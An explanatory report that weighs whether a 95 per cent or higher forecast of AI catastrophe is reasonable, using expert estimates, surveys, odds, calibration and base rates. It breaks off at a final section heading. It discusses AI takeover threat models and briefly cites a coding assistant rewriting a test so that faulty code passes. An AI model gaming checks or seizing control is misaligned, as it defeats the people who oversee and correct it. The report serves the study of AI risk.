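# Can a near-certain forecast of AI catastrophe be reasonable, and what would have to be true for it to be?

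## The forecast, the people who hold it, and the views it is tested against

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means an AI system that matches skilled humans across nearly all intellectual work. Several companies are trying to build it, and a few researchers and writers believe that their success would almost certainly lead to human extinction or a permanent loss of human control over the future. The best known are Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), who published the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in 2025. Most other people who study the danger and worry about it give much lower probabilities, commonly between 10 and 50 per cent.

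A near-certain forecast is one of about 95 per cent or more. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) used roughly the same range for "near certain" in a questionnaire. A forecast of 90 per cent is high but not near-certain. Moving from 90 to 95 per cent halves the chance that things turn out well. The odds of catastrophe, which are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen, rise from 9:1 to 19:1.

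### Terms

Superintelligence is an AI system far better than the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. Takeoff is the passage from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence, and it might take decades or days. People apply these words loosely. When the outlet Cybernews polled 103 AI researchers in October 2026, more than half thought that AGI would need a technological breakthrough, while some thought that AGI existed already, according to Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?*

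An AI system is misaligned when it pursues aims its developers did not intend. Misalignment can be trivial, as when a coding assistant rewrites a test so that its faulty program passes. The extreme case is a takeover, in which AI systems gain control over human affairs against human wishes and people cannot win it back. Takeover or extinction could happen without the other, because AI systems that took control might leave people alive, and a human group could use AI to design a lethal virus without any AI system seizing power.

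*The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) sorts the dangers by cause, distinguishing misalignment from misuse, where people deliberately use AI to do harm, and from systemic risk, where AI's spread through the economy and politics causes harm that no one intends. It calls a disaster "catastrophic" if it affects about a tenth of the world's population but recovery is possible, and "existential" if recovery is impossible. Writers on p(doom), a person's stated probability of AI catastrophe, usually mean a disaster without recovery. This report uses "catastrophe" in that sense, to mean human extinction or permanent loss of control over the future.

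### One person, several numbers

People who give different figures for p(doom) may still agree about the risk, because they are often answering different questions. The figure depends on whether "doom" means extinction or any permanent loss of control, whether the forecaster assumes that somebody builds superintelligence, and how many years the forecast covers.

Take an invented forecaster. She thinks that superintelligence built with present methods would permanently strip humans of control with a probability of 90 per cent, and that in two thirds of those cases everyone would die. She gives a 70 per cent chance that somebody builds it by 2050 and a 90 per cent chance by 2100. She expects any catastrophe to follow soon after, and she ignores every other route to disaster. Her honest answers run from 42 to 90 per cent:

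| Outcome | If somebody builds superintelligence | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any permanent loss of control, extinction included | 90% | 63% | 81% |
| Extinction only | 60% | 42% | 54% |

The two right-hand columns come from a weighted average. Write S for the arrival of superintelligence within the period and C for catastrophe. Then

P(C) = P(S) × P(C | S) + P(not S) × P(C | not S),

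where P(C | S) is the probability of catastrophe given that superintelligence arrives. The invented forecaster sets the last term to zero. On that assumption an unconditional forecast of 95 per cent requires both P(S) and P(C | S) to be at least 95 per cent. Someone can therefore feel sure that superintelligence would kill everyone, hope that governments will ban it in time, and end up with an unremarkable unconditional p(doom).

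Real estimates shift in the same way. Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center, more than doubled his 2023 estimate of the probability of AI takeover when he assumed that nobody made any policy effort to prevent it. Kestin and Soares included a similar condition in a questionnaire for the audience of a talk Soares gave at Harvard in March 2026. They took a question that AI researchers had answered in 2023 and added an instruction to assume that AI companies "proceed largely unimpeded by external intervention". The researchers' median answer had been 5 per cent. Among the 89 people who answered both before and after the talk, the median was about 50 per cent beforehand and 70 per cent afterwards. Most of the gap between the two groups cannot be attributed to the added condition. The audience had chosen to attend a talk about a book with a startling title, and Kestin and Soares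 list self-selection and two more years of AI progress among the likely reasons for the gap.

Anyone who forecasts catastrophe "within a decade" must also take a position on how fast AI will advance, which a forecaster who sets no deadline can leave open. Researchers' answers to that question are unstable. AI Impacts, a Berkeley group that has surveyed AI researchers since 2016, asked when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), respondents at the end of 2024 gave even odds by 2042. For the automation of every occupation, which sounds like nearly the same thing, the even-odds year was 2098.

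### What people have actually said

In *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)*, posted on 27 July 2022, Soares (writing as So8res, 2022) put "AGI ruin" at ">90% likely in our lifetimes" because survival needs many separate things to go right. The figure covers only misalignment. He left out misuse, which he thought would be a more tractable danger once the world had solved the other problems. He allowed that humanity might avoid the problem altogether, for instance by first learning to run faithful copies of human brains on computers, but his unconditional figure was still above 90%. His forecast is high by the usual reckoning, but it is near-certain only if ">90%" means well above 90%.

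Yudkowsky prefers not to give a percentage. The latest statement of his position in his own words is the title of his book with Soares, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. IBTimes Australia's *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* restated it in September 2026 as the claim that if laboratories build superhuman AI with present methods, "everyone dies". This forecast is nearly certain but conditional, and it includes no date or estimate of how likely anyone is to build such an AI. Reading it as "Yudkowsky thinks we will almost certainly die" adds a second forecast, that the world will not stop in time.

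Two researchers who share much of the MIRI authors' worry give far lower estimates. Christiano put the chance of AI takeover at 22 per cent in 2023, and Buck Shlegeris, who heads the safety group Redwood Research, put it at about 35 per cent in 2025. Christiano has since become more alarmed. Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, quotes him as now seeing "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". The quotation includes no new estimate, so the 22 per cent is best read as his view in 2023.

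That statement was one of several public estimates made in September 2026, after Jacob Coxon, who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned with a warning that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, head of alignment at Anthropic, endorsed the concern and gave his own estimate. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) reports it alongside those of Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and Marcus Williams of OpenAI. Williams's estimate is the highest of the three and the most heavily qualified. He gave 70 per cent within three years if there is neither regulation nor a coordinated slowdown. His figure comes second-hand from a press report.

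The non-profit Palisade Research interviewed Irving for a filmed series. It also interviewed Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, who called his own figure absurdly high. The interviews are a poor guide to opinion inside the laboratories because, as SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* notes, Palisade concedes that it recruited through its own contacts and that members of safety teams are over-represented. In the same weeks, Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate whose work underlies modern neural networks, told the BBC that 10 per cent within a decade seemed "not an unreasonable estimate", but also that nobody knows how to estimate the risk.

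### What researchers say when someone surveys them

People who volunteer a figure tend to have something to say about the risk. Surveys reach a wider group, though they have their own problems. In 2023 AI Impacts asked researchers how likely it was that progress in AI would lead to "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity. The 1,321 researchers who answered this version gave a median of 5 per cent and a mean of 16.2 per cent. A minority who gave very large numbers pulled up the mean. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) reports that the middle 90 per cent of the answers ran from 0 to 70 per cent. So only about one respondent in twenty answered 70 per cent or more, and no more than that can have answered 95 per cent.

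*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and Stewart, 2025), the peer-reviewed report on that survey, found that between 38 and 51 per cent of respondents gave at least a 10 per cent chance to outcomes as bad as extinction, again depending on how the question was worded.

The next round of the survey went out in December 2024, but AI Impacts did not publish it until September 2026. On the same general question, the median answer had doubled to 10 per cent, while the mean had risen only to 18.3 per cent. Across three versions of the question, with 1,489 answers, 51 per cent of researchers gave at least a 10 per cent chance and 26 per cent gave at least 25. Hanania, in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, reads the quartiles as 1, 10 and 25 per cent, with answers as high as 100, and concludes that the field cannot agree on anything. That goes a little far, because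 although the researchers disagree about whether the risk is negligible or serious, three quarters of them put it at or below about 25 per cent, which makes a near-certain forecast an outlier.

It is unclear how much weight the survey deserves. AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses of people who had published at six leading venues, and about 10 per cent replied. Portfolio repeats the surveyors' caution that employees of the leading AI companies are probably under-represented, because those companies publish less than they used to. The answers also predate the AI developments of 2025 and 2026. People who publish in machine learning are not necessarily specialists in AI catastrophe, and many respondents may have spent little time on the question.

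Smaller polls since then show similarly wide disagreement. The newspaper Svenska Dagbladet asked 50 Nordic researchers and experts how likely extinction or a comparable loss of control is before 2050. Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof* reports that three mathematics professors at Chalmers in Gothenburg answered 60 to 80 per cent, others called the risk low and the evidence very weak, and a further group thought too little is known to give a number. In the Cybernews poll, more than four in ten researchers put the chance of an AI catastrophe this century at 10 per cent or higher. Kauk put the 2023 question to 241 language models in November 2026 and got a median of 10.0 per cent. He thinks this is unlikely to be an independent judgement, because published surveys were probably in the models' training data.

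The table lists the main estimates, roughly from highest to lowest. They concern different outcomes and conditions, so neighbouring estimates may differ by more or less than their figures suggest. A dash means the estimate has no condition or deadline.

| Who | When | Outcome | Condition or time span | Estimate | Where |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eliezer Yudkowsky | 2025–26 | Everyone dies | If anyone builds superintelligence with present methods | No percentage; stated as a certainty | IBTimes Australia |
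| Nate Soares | July 2022 | "Ruin" through misaligned AGI | "In our lifetimes" | Above 90% | So8res |
| Marcus Williams | September 2026 | Extinction | Three years, without regulation or a coordinated slowdown | 70%, reportedly | *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* |
| Geoffrey Irving | 2026 | Extinction | — | About 50% | SMARTmania |
| Buck Shlegeris | 2025 | AI takeover | — | About 35% | His own statement |
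| Paul Christiano | 2023 | AI takeover | With realistic efforts to avoid it | 22% | His own statement |
| Evan Hubinger | 2026 | Extinction | Next decade | Above 10% | *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* |
| Neel Nanda | 2026 | Extinction | — | At least 10% | SMARTmania |
| Geoffrey Hinton | September 2026 | AI kills all humans | Within a decade | 10% "not unreasonable" | IBTimes Australia |
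| AI researchers | December 2024 | Extinction or similar disempowerment | — | Median 10%, mean 18.3% | Portfolio |
| AI researchers | 2023 | Extinction or similar disempowerment | — | Median 5%, mean 16.2% | Kauk |

Moving from the researchers' median of 10 per cent to 95 per cent requires multiplying the odds of catastrophe by 171. Starting from Shlegeris's 35 per cent, the factor is about 35. Evidence ten times as likely to turn up in a world headed for catastrophe as in one that is not would be strong by most standards. It would raise the 10 per cent estimate to about 53 per cent and the 35 per cent estimate to about 84 per cent, both still short of near-certainty.

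### The mainstream background views

Differences of that size rarely come from temperament alone. Usually people disagree about how the world works, and to find out where, it helps to have a fixed set of assumptions to compare against. Most AI safety researchers would accept something like these five:

1. Powerful AI will come from well-funded developers who use large-scale machine learning.
2. Weaker versions of a dangerous system will precede it by months or years.
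3. What developers learn about keeping weaker systems safe will partly carry over to stronger ones.
4. It is uncertain whether training gives AI systems dangerous aims.
5. Governments and companies will react, at least somewhat, to danger they can see.

The list is this reference's own summary, and informed people dispute every item on it. In the Cybernews poll, 69.6 per cent of researchers thought superintelligence would require a technological breakthrough, which counts against the first view if the breakthrough is cheap enough for a small team. The second view fails if takeoff is discontinuous, meaning that capability jumps so far above the earlier trend that weaker versions give little warning. The third view faces its hardest test at the first critical try, the first time an AI system could take over if it tried, because nobody can correct a failure afterwards.

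The fourth view has opponents on both sides. Yudkowsky and Soares think that dangerous aims are close to inevitable with present methods. Others suspect that systems trained on human writing may absorb human values fairly well. Greg Kestin, who moderated the Harvard event, raised that possibility with Soares on stage. Christiano wrote in 2023 that he had little sympathy for confidence in either direction. On the fifth view, Soares treats the American government's handling of COVID-19 as evidence of how well institutions respond to warnings. A more hopeful observer could point to September 2026, when Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for slower development and Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed. According to SMARTmania, Irving thought this was too little, since the companies could simply stop on their own.

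A person can hold all five views and still think catastrophe more likely than not, for example because they expect the lessons to carry over badly and the reaction to come late.

### Three questions under one word

"Reasonable" can mean several things when someone asks whether a forecast of 95 per cent is reasonable, and the answers need not agree.

One question is whether the forecast follows from its holder's own premises. This is a matter of logic and arithmetic, but it is easy to get wrong because arguments about AI tend to leave premises unstated. Under the post by So8res, titotal commented that the argument depended on an early rogue AI being almost certain to defeat humanity, which was not on the list of assumptions. Rob Bensinger, who had helped edit the post, replied with reasons to believe this, chiefly that human intelligence is so limited that an early AGI could far exceed it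 in science and engineering. Adding the premise makes the forecast follow more closely from the stated assumptions, but the premise must then be defended too.

A separate question is whether the forecast follows from the five mainstream views. If it does, most of the field has failed to see what its own views imply, which would be a serious charge. Otherwise, the forecast may still be right, but its holder has to state an additional assumption that most colleagues reject, such as a discontinuous takeoff or the near-inevitability of dangerous aims. This is a model disagreement, meaning a dispute about how the world works, so forecasters can't settle it by being more cautious or bolder.

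Whether the forecast is reasonable also depends on whether the disputed premises are reasonable and how confident anyone is entitled to be in them. A premise can be reasonable and still too uncertain to support a near-certain forecast. Suppose a forecaster is 80 per cent confident that her disputed premises are all true, and that catastrophe is certain if they are. Her overall estimate reaches 95 per cent only if she also puts the chance of catastrophe at 75 per cent or more when at least one of them is false. The disputed premises are then not enough to explain her estimate, because she would be far more pessimistic than most of her colleagues even without them.

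## Whether uncertainty about the future rules out a probability near one

Someone who finds every premise of the case for catastrophe convincing still has to allow for being wrong about some of them. In the LessWrong post *How can one rationally have very high or very low probabilities*, shminux (2023) put this challenge to confident people on both sides. The post described AI safety as "pre-paradigmatic", Thomas Kuhn's term for a field whose members do not yet share a theory. Pessimists reason that there are many ways to die and only one chance to get things right, while optimists see AI as one more disruptive invention and reason that earlier ones turned out well on balance. shminux could follow both arguments but could not see how either supported great confidence without sound theory or empirical confirmation.

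One commenter objected to the word "rationally", arguing that if most futures end in extinction, a high estimate is correct whatever state the field is in. That is true, but a correct estimate is rational only if the forecaster's evidence supports it. A woman who stakes her savings on a coin toss and wins was right about the coin, but she had no good reason to be certain. Similarly, catastrophe could happen even if the 95 per cent forecast was never reasonable.

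Another reply compared humanity to an airline pilot who has lost every control except the throttle and has no theory of how to fly with that alone. The pilot can't predict how long the flight will last or where it will end, but can predict that the plane will come down and that few of the places where it might do so are good. Someone can therefore be confident about an outcome without knowing how it will come about. But the pilot's confidence rests on gravity and a finite supply of fuel, which are very well understood, whereas people dispute the equivalent facts about AI.

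By the end of the discussion, shminux accepted that estimates anywhere from 10 to 90 per cent were not unreasonable in such a field, and objected only to more confident ones. The hard part is therefore justifying a move from 90 per cent to 95 or 99.

### How much evidence each step takes

Because evidence multiplies odds, the ratio of two estimates' odds is a better measure of how far apart they are than the difference between their percentages.

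| From | To | Odds before | Odds after | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 1% | 1:9,999 | 1:99 | 101 |
| 1% | 10% | 1:99 | 1:9 | 11 |
| 10% | 90% | 1:9 | 9:1 | 81 |
| 90% | 95% | 9:1 | 19:1 | 2.1 |
| 90% | 99% | 9:1 | 99:1 | 11 |

Raising a probability from 0.01 to 1 per cent takes more evidence than raising it from 10 to 90 per cent. In *Uncertainty about the future does not imply that AGI will go well*, the AI safety researcher Lauro Langosco (2023) uses this to argue that a 90 per cent probability of extinction from AI is less extreme than it sounds. He says the starting probability that a new technology will cause extinction is close to zero, so anyone who has reached 30 per cent for AI already relies heavily on their own reasoning about it and needs only somewhat more trust in that reasoning to reach 90.

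How far this helps depends on the starting point. A person who begins at 0.01 per cent must multiply the odds by 1,111 to reach 10 per cent, then by another 81 to reach 90 per cent. On a logarithmic scale of odds, the first step covers about three fifths of the distance. But most AI researchers do not argue for that first step publicly. They start at around 10 per cent, the median in the latest AI Impacts survey, and must still multiply the odds by 81 to reach 90 per cent.

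Four independent pieces of evidence would raise an estimate from 10 per cent to 90 per cent if each were three times as likely to turn up in a world heading for catastrophe as in a world that is not. Two more of the same strength would raise it to almost 99 per cent. This calculation works only if the pieces of evidence are independent. Six arguments that all assume AI systems will pursue long-term goals are not independent, because they all fail if that assumption is false. Multiplying a factor of three for each would count the same evidence several times.

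### Calibration, and what a wrong forecast costs

A forecaster is well calibrated if the things she calls 90 per cent likely happen about 90 per cent of the time. Future of Life Institute's *Predicting the Future of Life* (2016) distinguishes calibration from resolution, which is how close forecasts come to 0 or 100 per cent. Someone who gives a fair coin a 50 per cent chance of landing heads has perfect calibration but very low resolution. Someone who is sure of winning the lottery has high resolution but terrible calibration. High confidence is not a fault in itself, because someone who is sure of losing the lottery does well on both measures.

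A well-calibrated forecaster is still wrong about one in ten of the claims she makes with 90 per cent confidence. Langosco accordingly describes a 90 per cent forecaster as someone who expects the event but regularly changes her mind about claims of that kind. To be well calibrated at 99 per cent, she can be wrong only once in a hundred, and few people manage that. In experiments with trivia questions, people who say they are 99 per cent sure are wrong about a fifth of the time.

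The logarithmic score measures such errors by taking the negative logarithm of the probability a forecaster gave to what happened, so a lower score is better.

| Forecast that an event will happen | Penalty if it happens | Penalty if it does not |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 90% | 0.11 | 2.30 |
| 95% | 0.05 | 3.00 |
| 99% | 0.01 | 4.61 |
| 100% | 0 | Infinite |

Under logarithmic scoring, a forecaster who moves from 90 to 99 per cent reduces her penalty by about 0.1 if she is right and increases it by 2.3 if she is wrong. The move improves her expected score only if such events happen more than 96 per cent of the time. For a move from 90 to 95 per cent, the threshold is about 93 per cent. One wrong forecast at 99 per cent adds as much penalty as about 458 correct ones. The people in the trivia experiments would have scored better by answering 50 per cent to every question they felt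 99 per cent sure about.

Yudkowsky once bet on a forecast of roughly this strength. In the comments on his post *Disjunctions, Antipredictions, Etc* (2008), a user called Unknown predicted that somebody would build a superintelligent AI without paying any attention to making it friendly, and that the world would not end. Yudkowsky accepted $10 immediately and promised to pay $1,000, adjusted for inflation, if both came true. Leaving interest aside, he breaks even if the chance of having to pay is 1 per cent. The bet implies less confidence in catastrophe than those odds suggest, because he also keeps the money if nobody ever builds such an AI. If the world did end, nobody would be left to confirm that he had won.

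For the same reason, nobody can score forecasts of extinction directly. A forecaster's record on other questions might still be informative, though the Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor doubt it in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. If someone with an excellent record on elections announced without evidence that aliens would land within a year, nobody should believe it, because skill at predicting elections has no known connection with aliens. Narayanan and Kapoor think AI extinction is just as far from anything forecasters have practised on.

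Extreme probabilities are also hard to test statistically. If two forecasters know the true probability of every event, but one of them never says less than 1 per cent, someone would need to compare about a hundred million forecasts to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing the better forecaster come out ahead on the logarithmic score. By symmetry, the same holds for a forecaster who never says more than 99 per cent. This makes it hard to tell whether 99 per cent or 99.99 per cent is the better forecast. It hardly affects the dispute between 50 and 95 per cent, where a few dozen settled questions would show who was right, but there aren't a few dozen settled questions that resemble the question of AI catastrophe.

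### Langosco's defence of high estimates

Langosco describes a conversation he says he has heard many times. Alice puts p(doom) high because she thinks nobody knows how to control an AGI or how to persuade the world not to build one. Bob replies that people are bad at predicting the future, especially new technology, so her estimate is overconfident and should be much lower. Langosco says he has heard this exchange between people whose estimates were 10 and 0.5 per cent, and also between people whose estimates were 90 and 10 per cent. The appeal to uncertainty therefore does not, by itself, establish how high a reasonable estimate can be. Anyone who uses it to reject 90 per cent has to explain why it does not count equally against 10 per cent.

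His own argument has four premises.

1. Some undertakings succeed by default and others fail by default. Modern aviation is of the first kind, since a crash usually takes several independent failures at once. A new computer program is of the second kind. The programmer fixes the first bug, and the second is enough to crash the program anyway.
2. Undertakings tend to fail by default when people attempt them for the first time, as with rocket prototypes, or when a competent adversary is trying to break them, as in computer security. Building AGI involves both.
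3. When failure is the default, a mistake in the forecaster's picture rarely helps. A security chief who believes that her company's software is insecure gets no comfort from a colleague who tells her that she does not fully understand it. She may well be wrong about the details, but a system its own engineers do not understand is probably even less secure than they think.
4. If people get superhuman AGI wrong, the default outcome is extinction, and nobody is ready to get it right.

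If all four hold, more uncertainty should make Alice more pessimistic. Langosco concludes that Bob should drop the general appeal to humility and give concrete reasons for hope, such as a plausible way for governments to delay AGI for forty years while researchers solve the technical problem.

This works as a reply to Bob, but the pandemic example that Langosco offers in support is weaker. People who said in February 2020, with about 90 per cent confidence, that COVID-19 would be a disaster were right overall, although they got many details wrong. However, this is only one success, chosen in hindsight, and the forecasters could draw on a long history of epidemics.

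The security analogy also assumes that there will be an adversary. Software companies know that attackers exist because attackers break into software every day, but whether a future AI system will be an adversary depends on its goals. An insecure system can also go unbreached for years, and engineers can usually repair it after a breach. New programs fail at first but mostly work in the end because programmers can keep trying. Failure by default leads to extinction only if people cannot recover from the first serious failure, and the second and third mainstream views (that weaker systems will give warning, and that lessons from them will partly carry over) make that less likely.

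Commenters under the post raised the same difficulty in general terms. One could not see how anyone concludes that failure is the default without first assuming the model of AI that sceptics dispute, in which an accident produces a superintelligence with a more or less random goal. Another compared the problem to a huge bomb made from a hypothetical chemical. The doubts that ought to lower the estimate are about whether anyone can make the chemical and whether it would react, rather than whether someone could defuse the bomb. Langosco largely agreed. He answered that he had never meant to call AI safety a default-failure problem without reasons for thinking so, and that he did not expect the post to persuade a sceptic that p(doom) is high.

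He does accept one version of Bob's argument, which he illustrates with a hypothetical forecaster. She goes through the ways AGI development might unfold and finds that almost all of them end in extinction, so her model puts the probability at 99 per cent. She knows that the model is almost certainly wrong somewhere. Most technical surprises would make matters worse, but some other surprises could help. For instance, regulation might delay AGI by ten years while better tools for inspecting AI systems produced convincing demonstrations of the danger and made scientists more careful. No single story like this is likely, but she gives them about 10 per cent together, so her overall estimate is 90 per cent.

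Langosco says that his reasoning is similar but these numbers are not his own, and that he does not put p(doom) above 90 per cent. So the worked example in the best-known defence of high estimates against the charge of overconfidence gives a probability that is high but not near one.

### What to expect if the model is wrong

A simple formula shows what would take the estimate further. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, introduced it to the study of catastrophic risk while examining claims that particle colliders were safe. They observed that a calculated probability holds only if the argument behind it is sound. The overall probability is again a weighted average:

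total = w × (estimate inside the model) + (1 − w) × (estimate if the model is wrong),

where w is the probability that the model is right. Ord and colleagues wrote mainly about tiny probabilities, for which even a small chance of error matters a great deal. They note that the situation is symmetric, and that doubt about an argument lowers an extremely high estimate just as it raises an extremely low one.

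Suppose a forecaster uses a model in which the probability of AI catastrophe is 99 per cent. She thinks there is a one in ten chance that the model is wrong, in which case she would put the probability at 50 per cent. Her overall estimate is then 94.1 per cent. Humanity's chance of escape has risen from 1 per cent to 5.9 per cent, and nearly all of that 5.9 per cent comes from the possibility that the model is wrong.

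We can also use the formula in reverse to calculate how much trust in the model a given total requires. In each row below, the estimate inside the model is 99 per cent.

| Estimate if the model is wrong | w needed for a total of 90% | w needed for a total of 95% |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.90 | 0.96 |
| 35% | 0.86 | 0.94 |
| 50% | 0.82 | 0.92 |
| 70% | 0.69 | 0.86 |
| 90% | None | 0.56 |

Suppose a forecaster's model puts the probability of catastrophe at 99 per cent. If she would give even odds were the model wrong, she must be about 92 per cent sure of the model to reach an overall probability of 95 per cent. If she would instead give 90 per cent, she needs to be only about 56 per cent sure. This lower requirement depends on the strong claim that catastrophe is still nine times as likely as survival if her model is wrong.

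The two sides disagree about what to expect if the pessimists' model is wrong. A mainstream researcher who stops believing the model goes back to something like her own view, which gives a probability of catastrophe of perhaps 10 or 35 per cent. A pessimist who stops believing it expects to find some other reason why things go badly, as Langosco does when he writes that almost all surprises are bad. He has a point about surprises in how the first AGI works, since safety plans usually assume something about how the system works and fail if the assumption is false. But if someone already expects AI systems to have dangerous aims, any surprise about whether they will have such aims can only be good news.

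Ord and colleagues break the chance that an argument is sound into three parts: the chance that the general theory is adequate, that the specific model drawn from it is adequate, and that the calculations are correct. As a rough guide to how often ordinary science goes wrong, they cite a statistical estimate that journals would retract between one in a thousand and one in a hundred biomedical papers if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones. Retraction catches only the worst mistakes. Forecasts of AI catastrophe involve little calculation, so most of the doubt is about whether the theory is adequate. Being 92 per cent sure of a theory is a strong claim in a field that has not settled on one.

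A forecaster can reach near-certainty without so much trust in any one argument. Ord and colleagues point out that a second, independent argument reduces the chance that every argument fails. Suppose two independent arguments are each 80 per cent likely to be sound, and either one, if sound, would make catastrophe 99 per cent likely. The probability that at least one is sound is 96 per cent. Even if the forecaster puts catastrophe at only 50 per cent when both fail, her overall probability is about 97 per cent. She would have to examine the structure of the case for AI catastrophe, rather than rely on humility, to determine whether it really consists of separate arguments in this sense.

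### Counting possible futures

Some pessimists think that no model is needed, because ignorance alone is reason to expect extinction. Their argument builds on a 2008 post by Yudkowsky, in which a reporter asks a man about his chances in a new Australian lottery. "Fifty-fifty," the man says, "either I win or I don't." He is misapplying the principle of indifference, which says that someone with no reason to favour any possibility should treat them all as equally likely. He applies it to winning and not winning, when he should apply it to the millions of possible combinations of balls, only one of which is his. "You won't win" sounds like a bold prediction, but it requires no special knowledge. Yudkowsky calls such a claim an antiprediction. Another of his examples is that aliens, if anyone ever meets them, will not have a sense of humour.

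He has since applied the same reasoning to AI, arguing that people who treat good and bad outcomes as both fairly likely, just because those are the two possibilities, repeat the mistake of the man with the lottery ticket. If a superintelligence rearranges the solar system and nobody can say how, the forecaster should spread her uncertainty over all the arrangements it might choose, and hardly any of those contain living people. The crudest version of the argument is that most configurations of atoms contain no humans, so maximum uncertainty implies almost certain extinction.

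The usual reply is that a uniform prior (equal probability for every possibility) gives different answers depending on how one divides up the possibilities. Someone could instead assign equal probability to every number of people alive after superintelligence arrives, from zero to the population of an intergalactic civilisation. Extinction would then be almost impossible, because zero is only one of an astronomical number of values. Or she could give each living person an independent 50 per cent chance of survival, in which case about half of humanity would die and the probability that everyone dies would be close to zero. Nobody should believe either calculation, but both have the same form as the argument from atoms, so ignorance alone cannot support that argument's conclusion.

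Treating every outcome as equally likely works for the lottery because a machine mixes the balls without favouring any combination. People's plans make some outcomes more likely than others. Most arrangements of the metal in an aircraft factory are not aeroplanes, but the factory produces aeroplanes because engineers set out to build them. Somebody in 1900 who treated every arrangement of the Earth's atoms as equally likely should have been sure that the Earth would be lifeless by 2000, because most of those arrangements contain no life.

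The argument therefore needs the premise that a superintelligence will push the world hard towards a goal that doesn't include keeping people alive. If that is true, the lottery comparison is apt and extinction is very likely. This premise is a claim about what goals AI systems will have. It may be right, but it needs evidence about how developers train AI systems, and the number of possible futures does not support it.

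The same post contains a stricter standard that near-certain forecasters could apply to themselves. Yudkowsky writes that a forecaster should ask what she thinks she knows and why she thinks she knows it. He also suggests that she imagine events going against her clever analysis and ask whether she would be as indignant as if Mars had started orbiting the Sun in squares. If she would, she must have an extremely strong argument, and she should be able to say what it is.

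### Base rates and the burden of proof

Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, thinks that forecasts giving the collapse of civilisation, a wider category than extinction, a probability above 90 per cent face a heavy burden of proof. He argues that such a collapse would be unprecedented, that the future is hard to predict, and that it is not enough to say that nobody can name a likely path to success. People have worried in advance about many dangers to civilisation without seeing a clear way to deal with them, and those dangers did not end in catastrophe. He can also imagine AI development going reasonably well without anyone handling it especially well.

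One critic replied that "unprecedented" is no objection, because every possible future is unprecedented. Economic growth of 2 per cent a year would make the economy about 380 times as large after 300 years, and growth cannot continue at that rate forever. Something strange therefore has to happen, and collapse may be no stranger than the alternatives. Karnofsky answered that more than 90 per cent confidence in anything is very hard to justify without a strong base rate, the frequency with which similar things have happened before, and here there is none. He had not meant that unprecedented events are improbable as such. A third participant concluded that if the coming century is bound to be strange, nobody's model of it deserves much trust, and a probability close to one needs a conclusive argument. The critic agreed, and said this was close to his own reason for not being almost certain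 of doom.

Karnofsky's 90 per cent threshold is somewhat arbitrary, but the principle behind it is sound, provided that a strong theory can take the place of a base rate. People are rightly certain that the next design for a perpetual motion machine will fail, and they would be certain even if nobody had ever tried to build one.

Narayanan and Kapoor go much further and hold that no estimate of the probability of extinction from AI, whether 95 per cent or 1, has enough support to guide policy. They consider three ways a forecaster might justify an estimate to a sceptic. The first is induction from a reference class, a set of similar past events. An insurer, for example, works out a driver's risk from the accidents of comparable drivers. Extinction from AI has no such class. Forecasters have tried animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that cause mass deaths, but none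 of these has any bearing on whether people will build a superintelligence or lose control of it.

Theory can sometimes support a forecast when there are no past cases. Astronomers have never seen an asteroid destroy a civilisation, but they have recorded thousands of small impacts, can extrapolate from them to the frequency of large ones, and can use nuclear test data to estimate how much dust would ruin agriculture worldwide. There is no comparable physics for AI, so forecasters are left with subjective judgement, and Narayanan and Kapoor call the resulting probabilities "feelings dressed up as numbers".

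Different reference classes can give almost any estimate of the risk. In *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, the blogger Scott Alexander gives two examples. There have been about a hundred major inventions since agriculture, and none has killed everyone, which suggests a risk of about 0 per cent. But ancestral human species have given rise to more intelligent successors about a dozen times, and by his account the successor wiped out its predecessor every time, which suggests a risk of 100 per cent. The second comparison is shaky because no earlier species designed its successor or had any say in what it would want.

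Neither record supports near-certainty, even taken at face value. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard correction for short records, adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the tally. With this correction, no disasters in a hundred gives a probability of about 1 per cent, and twelve out of twelve gives about 93 per cent. The second figure is just below 95 per cent, even though it comes from the most frightening reference class, which few people would accept.

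Narayanan and Kapoor's critique gives little help to anyone who has to make a decision. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) responds to the complaint that AI forecasts have no objective basis by pointing to the engineers who warned against launching the space shuttle *Challenger*, who also had no large statistical trials to draw on. Risk managers routinely work with imprecise and contested expert judgements, and they have no alternative when doing nothing is itself one of the options. This is a good reason to use rough estimates, but their imprecision also makes near-certainty harder to defend. A rough estimate of 95 per cent is hard to distinguish from one of 85 per cent, even though the odds of catastrophe are more than three times as high at 95 per cent.

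### The same tests applied to estimates near zero

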